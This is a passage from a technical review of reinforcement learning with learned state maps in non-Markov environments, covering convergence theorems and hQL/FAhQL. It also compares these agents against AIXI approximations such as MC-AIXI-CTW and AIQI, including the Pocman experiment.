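Hutter gives an example with four observations, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a map that keeps only the second digit. From 00 the next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while from 10 it is always 1, so the two-state process is not an MDP. But the rewards exactly offset this difference. With γ = 0.9, observations 00 and 10 both have a value of about 4.74, and 01 and 11 both have a value of about 5.26, so merging each pair is harmless.

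Merging histories just because they share a best action is unsafe. In another of his examples, action α gives a reward of 1/6 in the first situation and 1 in the second, while β gives 0 and 1/2, so α is better in both. But α always leads to the first situation, and β leads to each half the time. If the agent merges the two situations and judges each action by its average reward when repeated, α gets 1/6 and β gets 1/4, so the agent chooses β.

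The bound becomes loose when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the value used in all the 2013 tests, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 100 requires ε to be at most 0.00005. The seven-leaf Tiger tree has a much larger ε because it puts O, R, R and L, R, R in the same state, although opening the left door is worth about 6.7 after one and −6.5 after the other. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its ε is at least 0.12, so the bound allows a loss greater than any possible return. The theorem therefore does not explain why the tree works reasonably well on Tiger.

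Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, prove that Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values when the condition holds exactly. Besides Q-learning's usual conditions on learning rates and exploration, they require bounded rewards and an ergodic state process, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other under any policy. In the proof, each history defines its own averaged update. Every such update moves the estimates towards the same optimal values, multiplying the largest error by at most γ, so the order of the updates does not affect convergence.

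One of Majeed and Hutter's test problems is a lock whose chance of accepting the right key depends on the share of keys it has accepted over its entire history. No finite set of hidden states describes the lock, yet Q-learning on three states found the correct values. Majeed and Hutter chose the rewards to cancel the effect of the changing chance, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't show how often such problems arise. They leave open the case where the equality is only approximate, and do not address how an agent would learn the map.

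Neither paper shows that minimising the Q-learning cost finds a map of this kind. Hutter notes that an agent cannot check his condition in practice, and that even a single-state map satisfies its own Bellman equations exactly. He suggests comparing maps instead, and preferring a coarser map if a finer one assigns the same Q-values and best actions to the states that the coarser map merges. His search procedure assumes unlimited data, and he leaves a learning algorithm with guarantees to future work. He also cites a family of algorithms, beginning with BLB, that choose among maps with proven bounds on lost reward, provided at least one of the maps yields an MDP.

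### Newer convergence results

More recent work drops the requirement that the map preserve optimal values and studies what Q-learning converges to when the map is fixed in advance. In *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) study agents that compute each new state from the previous state, the action and the new observation. They add a regulariser, such as a term that rewards randomness in the policy, and prove that Q-learning converges under a fixed behaviour policy that keeps visiting every state and action. The limit depends on that behaviour policy.

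In Tiger, for example, when the last two reports agree, opening the safer door is worth about 6.7 on average if the agent always listens a fixed number of times first, but about 4.8 if it opens a door as soon as two reports agree. The value is lower because more openings follow a conflicting report under the second policy. The 2013 agent changes its policy every epoch, so the values it should learn for a given map can also change. Sinha and colleagues point out another benefit of regularisation: it produces random policies, which can outperform deterministic ones when states hide information.

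*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) covers both tables and weighted sums. With a table and a fixed exploration policy, Q-learning converges if long-run frequencies settle and every state-action pair keeps recurring. It converges to the optimal Q-values of an artificial MDP built from those frequencies. This result applies to a fixed suffix tree, but it also requires shrinking learning rates, whereas the 2013 tests on Tiger and Cheese Maze used a constant rate of 0.01.

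Kara finds that convergence is not guaranteed in general with a weighted sum. It is guaranteed if the features describe the artificial MDP's rewards and transitions perfectly, if the exploration policy stays close enough to the greedy one, or if the features divide the situations into separate cells, which amounts to using a table. Event selectors do not meet the last condition, because several features can be on at once. FAhQL therefore has no general convergence guarantee, even with its features and exploration policy held fixed.

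Other researchers avoid choosing among maps. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) fixes a window of recent observations and learns a model on it. More data reduces the model's error, but the error from ignoring older observations shrinks only if the window is longer. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training the policy and the rule that updates the agent's memory together, using cumulative reward directly as the objective for both. This removes the need for a separate criterion such as code length or temporal-difference error.

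### The price of search and storage

Daswani ends the summary of his thesis with two remaining problems. The framework needs a stochastic search to minimise the cost, and it has to store the history uncompressed. In 2009, Hutter had already named better stochastic search as a major open problem.

The two problems make each other worse, because each candidate needs its own run of Q-learning over the agent's whole stored history. In a small test with ten candidates per epoch, that history grows from 200 steps to 10,200. Even with one pass through the history per candidate, scoring the candidates takes more than five million Q-value updates for 10,000 actions, and the agent usually made several passes. Doubling the number of epochs roughly quadruples the number of updates.

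If the agent kept only the current map's states and Q-values, it would save memory but could no longer score most alternative maps. Scoring a tree that goes one observation further back requires observations that the current tree doesn't use.

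## Judging the agent against approximations of AIXI

In their small tests, Daswani and colleagues compared hQL and FAhQL only with an earlier ΦMDP agent. On Pocman, their one large problem, they chose MC-AIXI-CTW for comparison, an agent from outside the ΦMDP framework that they considered the best performer on it. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) designed MC-AIXI-CTW in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* as a direct approximation of AIXI, the ideal agent to which ΦMDP is also related.

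### AIXI and its computable approximation

AIXI learns by weighting environments and acts by planning with the weighted mixture. Every computable environment ρ starts with weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, where $K(\rho)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The agent chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{x_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{x_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\dots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{\rho}2^{-K(\rho)}\rho(x_{1:t+m}\mid a_{1:t+m})$$

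Here $x_t$ is the percept (observation and reward) that follows action $a_t$. The last sum is the learning part, which gives more weight to environments that are simple and that gave high probability to the history so far. The alternating maxima and sums are the planning part, which extends $m$ steps past the current one. The sums average over possible percepts, and the maxima select the best action at each future step.

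If the true environment μ is computable, the expected squared errors of AIXI's predictions add up to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ over its lifetime, or about 693 if the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long. AIXI is also Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward under the same prior weights. It plans for what it might learn, so it explores when it expects the information to gain more reward than exploring gives up. But AIXI sums over all environments, and no algorithm can compute that sum.

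MC-AIXI-CTW replaces that sum with a mixture of suffix trees. Unlike hQL's trees, these work on single bits and predict the next bit. A leaf that has recorded $a$ zeros and $b$ ones predicts a one with probability $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$. A tree's prior weight is $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of bits needed to describe its shape.

With a maximum depth of one bit there are only two trees, one without memory and one that uses the last bit, and each starts with weight 1/2. Suppose the agent sees 0 and then 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The tree with memory assigns the last eight bits 70 times the probability that the other tree does, so its weight rises to 70/71, or about 0.986. It assigns probability 0.9 to the next bit being 1, the tree without memory assigns 0.5, and the mixture assigns 0.89.

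For trees up to $D$ bits deep, a direct calculation would take time of order $2^{2^D}$. An algorithm called Context Tree Weighting (CTW) gets the same answer in time proportional to $D$. Each node averages two probabilities for the bits seen in its context, one for stopping there and one for splitting further:

$$P_{\text{node}} = \tfrac12 P_{\text{stop}} + \tfrac12 P_{\text{child }0}\,P_{\text{child }1}$$

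A new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so the agent never has to list the trees.

For planning, MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures from the mixture. Each simulation favors actions that did well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for actions seldom tried. When it reaches a situation not simulated before, it continues with random actions up to the horizon. The agent then updates the average return of every action along the way. In Pocman, two bits encode an action and 24 bits a percept, so an exact search over four steps would cover $2^{104}$ combinations. Veness and colleagues used 500 simulations per action.

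This works well on small problems, given enough computing time. On Tiger, Veness and colleagues report an average reward of 1.12 per step after 25,000 steps of experience, using 25,000 simulations and about 10.6 seconds per action. That matches, within sampling error, the average of 1.08 for the policy that counts reports and waits for a lead of two.

### What hQL keeps of AIXI

| | AIXI | MC-AIXI-CTW | hQL |
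|---|---|---|---|
| Learns | Mixture of all computable environments | Mixture of suffix trees over recent bits | One feature map and its Q-values |
| Favours simplicity through | Weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$ | Weight $2^{-\Gamma}$ | Penalty on the size of the Q-table |
| Chooses an action by | Exact planning | Sampled planning | Looking up the highest Q-value |
| Explores | As part of its plan | Mostly at random | At random |

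Like AIXI, hQL starts without a model of its environment, learns only from its history and prefers simple explanations. Unlike AIXI, it is not Bayes-optimal, and keeping only one map can lead to bad decisions when the evidence is weak. Suppose an agent with a mixture gives two maps probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A risky action is worth 2 under the first map and −5 under the second, while a safe action is worth 1 under both. The risky action's expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, so the agent chooses the safe action, whereas an agent that has kept only the first map chooses the risky one because it expects 2 instead of 1.

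Storing Q-values has advantages too. MC-AIXI-CTW has to search again before every action, which Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter named as its drawback in their 2014 survey. Q-values also reflect distant rewards, whereas a four-step search ignores everything after the fourth step. The short horizon also undermines MC-AIXI-CTW's exploration. Its planning gives no value to information that is useful only beyond the horizon, so Veness and colleagues added random actions.

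Hutter described ΦMDP in 2009 as "a scaled-down practical instantiation of AIXI". That fits his original cost fairly well. The negative logarithm of one term in AIXI's mixture is

$$K(\rho) - \log_2 \rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

This is a code length, the sum of the bits that describe the environment and the bits that encode the percepts. Choosing the shortest code therefore resembles keeping only the largest term of the mixture. With suffix trees, where the states determine the observations, the old cost encodes every percept. After choosing a model, the original agent planned with it.

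The description fits hQL much less well. Its criterion assigns no probability to the observations, so a map's score is not comparable to a weight in AIXI's mixture, and the agent has no model to plan with. The 2013 paper removed the need to predict irrelevant observations, and with it most of what had linked the framework to AIXI. hQL is closer to ordinary Q-learning with an added search for states.

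### The Pocman experiment

Pocman takes place in a 17 × 17 Pac-Man maze with four ghosts. The agent does not know the layout and receives 16 bits per step. Four indicate adjacent walls, four visible food, and four the directions in which it can see a ghost. Three indicate whether food is within two, three or four squares, and one indicates whether a power pill is active. The reward is −1 for each move, −10 for hitting a wall, +10 for eating a pellet, +100 for clearing the maze and −50 for being caught. The game has about $10^{60}$ hidden states.

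Daswani and colleagues used FAhQL with the bit selector. To keep computation manageable, they made only one Q-learning pass for each candidate map, searched for a new map every 200 steps and limited the stored history to about 100,000 steps. The limit stops the computation needed to score a map from growing, but the agent loses its oldest experience.

| Agent | Cores | Memory (GB) | Hours | Steps completed |
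|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 96 bits of context | 8 | 32 | 60 | 100,000 |
| MC-AIXI-CTW, 48 bits of context | 8 | 14.5 | 49.5 | 350,000 |
| FAhQL | 1 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 350,000 |

The 96-bit version, which used the original settings, ran out of memory after 100,000 steps. The exploration rate started at 0.9999 and was multiplied by 0.99999 at each step, so the agent was still choosing about 37% of its actions at random when the run ended. That share would have fallen to 3% by 350,000 steps. The run was therefore too short to show how well the full agent plays.

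Daswani and colleagues used the 48-bit version to compare rewards. Its memory held about two observations and it searched two steps ahead, while FAhQL could use four observations. They argued that the shorter memory and search might even help, because decent play only requires avoiding walls and ghosts and eating adjacent food. But the agent can smell food up to four squares away, and a two-step search cannot plan a route to food at that distance. In Veness and colleagues' own Pocman tests, MC-AIXI-CTW earned more with more simulations and more experience.

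Each agent also had only one run, so the reward curves, which are rolling averages over 100,000 steps, don't show how much results vary between runs. In the 2013 paper, Daswani and colleagues call the rewards "comparable". In the 2014 survey, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter write that hQL "outperformed" MC-AIXI-CTW on Pocman, but they cite the 2013 paper and report no new runs. Daswani also claims better performance in the summary of his thesis. The published curves support the word "comparable", and only against the reduced MC-AIXI-CTW.

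The evidence that FAhQL uses less memory and time is better. Daswani and colleagues put the memory saving at 36 times in their abstract and 20 times in their conclusion. Their measurements support the first figure, since 14.5/0.4 is about 36. FAhQL also took about a third of the time, using one core while its rival used eight. The designs alone make a large memory saving plausible, because FAhQL stores a limited history and a few hundred weights at most, while the 48-bit rival can add more than a thousand tree nodes per step. But the exact ratio also depends on the programs, and Veness and colleagues had run their 96-bit Pocman tests on a machine with 24 GB. The time saving depends partly on how often FAhQL searches for a new map, which the user can set.

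The experiment is weaker evidence for the map-size penalty. With β = 2 and 100,000 steps of history, one extra feature adds four weights and about 66 to the cost. The search temperature stayed at almost exactly 4,000, so the agent would accept a useless feature about 98% of the time. The penalty therefore had little effect on the search, though it could still affect which map had the lowest recorded cost.

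FAhQL also needed far less experience than CTMRL, an earlier related agent that Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter built in 2012. CTMRL took 100 million steps on Pocman because it discarded its models at the start of every learning loop to save memory.

### Choosing features for an AIXI approximation

Feature selection can be combined with the mixture and the planning. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) uses an adapted ΦMDP cost to choose the inputs of an agent much like MC-AIXI-CTW. The inputs are predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the history, such as whether the infection rate has passed some level. They let the agent use facts that a tree over recent bits would need enormous depth to capture.

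Like Daswani and colleagues, they objected that the original cost encodes states whether or not they are relevant to reward. They therefore dropped the state term and kept the code lengths of the rewards and the map. In practice they approximate this cost by looking for predicates that help identify when a particular reward is unusually likely. They test many random subsets of predicates and keep the predicates that repeatedly prove informative. CTW then builds its mixture on the chosen predicates, and the agent plans by sampled search.

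Dropping the state term has its own drawback. Suppose the agent sees L or R and then chooses a door. The matching door leads to a room with reward 1, and the other leads to a room with reward 0. A map that merges L and R still predicts every reward, because the room determines the reward, so the reduced cost is lower for this map than for the larger one that separates them. But an agent using the merged map cannot tell which door to choose. The Q-learning cost handles this case correctly because, if the agent has chosen doors at random, the merged map leaves an error at the first step and the separate map leaves none.

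Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested their agent on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. At each step it could do nothing, vaccinate a group or quarantine one, and it had 1,489 predicates to choose from. It learned to end outbreaks, while two older methods that split states one at a time, U-Tree and PARSS-DT, did not improve even with the same predicates. When the researchers replaced their selection method with a standard one, random forests, their agent stopped learning too, so the choice of features mattered greatly. The agent was still not optimal, and in one setting it kept vaccinating people after further doses had stopped helping, because its predicates did not record enough about past vaccinations. Yang-Zhao and colleagues did not test hQL, so the experiment does not show which criterion chooses better features.

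### AIQI: a mixture without an environment model

Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) kept the mixture but removed the environment model and the planning. Their agent, AIQI, mixes predictors of its future return. For each action, it predicts a probability distribution over the discounted reward of the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. It usually takes the action with the highest expected return, but with probability τ it acts at random.

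The agent has to wait for each return, which complicates learning. If $H$ is 3, the return from step 7 includes the rewards of steps 7, 8 and 9, so the agent doesn't know it until step 10. AIQI therefore rotates through $N$ separate mixtures, where $N$ is at least $H$. If $N$ is also 3, the mixture used at step 10 learns from the returns of steps 1, 4 and 7, which are all complete by then.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected return eventually stays within any chosen ε of the best possible. It also eventually comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal return, so AIQI approximately recovers the Bayes-optimality that hQL gives up. The proof first shows that the predictions become accurate for the agent's own policy. Choosing the action with the highest predicted return is then nearly the best single change the agent could make to that policy. Random exploration also keeps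 the predictions accurate for nearby policies, so Kim and Lee can combine these one-step results into a bound on the whole policy.

The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that each mixture already contains the correct predictor of AIQI's returns. Those returns depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on the mixtures, so the requirement is circular. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The theorem also requires a horizon of 917 steps, 10,000 return levels and 1,307 separate mixtures when γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1, rewards are between 0 and 1, and returns are scaled to the same range.

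AIQI learns from complete sampled returns, whereas hQL's targets include its own estimate of the next state's value. Using complete returns removes the bias of squared temporal-difference error, because the targets no longer depend on the candidate map. In the earlier example, where state B gives a reward of 10 for one action and C gives a reward of 1 for the other, the converged temporal-difference error was lower for the map that merges B and C. With complete returns as targets, the squared error is about 17.7 for the better map, which separates them, and 30.3 for the merged one. The coin flip that leads to B or C now adds the same amount to both maps' errors.

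In exchange, AIQI loses Q-learning's ability to learn a good policy from someone else's behaviour. Kim and Lee prove this with a task in which always choosing action 1 earns 1 at the end of an episode. Starting with 1 and later choosing another action earns 0, and starting with any other action earns a small certain reward, say 0.2. Suppose the recorded policy often starts with 1 but completes the sequence only 10% of the time. The average return after starting with 1 is then 0.1, so AIQI learns to avoid it. Q-learning on a map that tracks the actions so far would learn that the sequence can be completed and is worth 1. AIXI also succeeds in tasks of this kind, because it becomes optimal from the recorded data if any policy can.

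Kim and Lee tested a computable version, AIQI-CTW, against MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game and a 4 × 4 grid, with eight random seeds for each. AIQI-CTW did better on all three for the same computing time. As in the Pocman experiment, the competing agent had reduced resources. MC-AIXI-CTW ran for 10,000 steps with 200 simulations per action, or 40 on the grid, whereas Veness and colleagues had needed 5 million steps for near-optimal poker and 5,000 simulations for rock-paper-scissors. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps. The result shows that skipping the search improves performance when computing time is short. The experiments do not test the theorem, which requires $N$ to be larger than $H$, because they set the two equal.

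Daswani and colleagues had already built a model-free agent for the same general setting, but had not proved that it learns to act well. Kim and Lee place this gap between two earlier results. Hutter's 2014 theorem shows that good maps exist but not how to learn them, while *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* deals with learning a map but leaves control to future work. AIQI does not fill this gap for hQL, because its proof relies on a mixture, which does not require selecting a single map.
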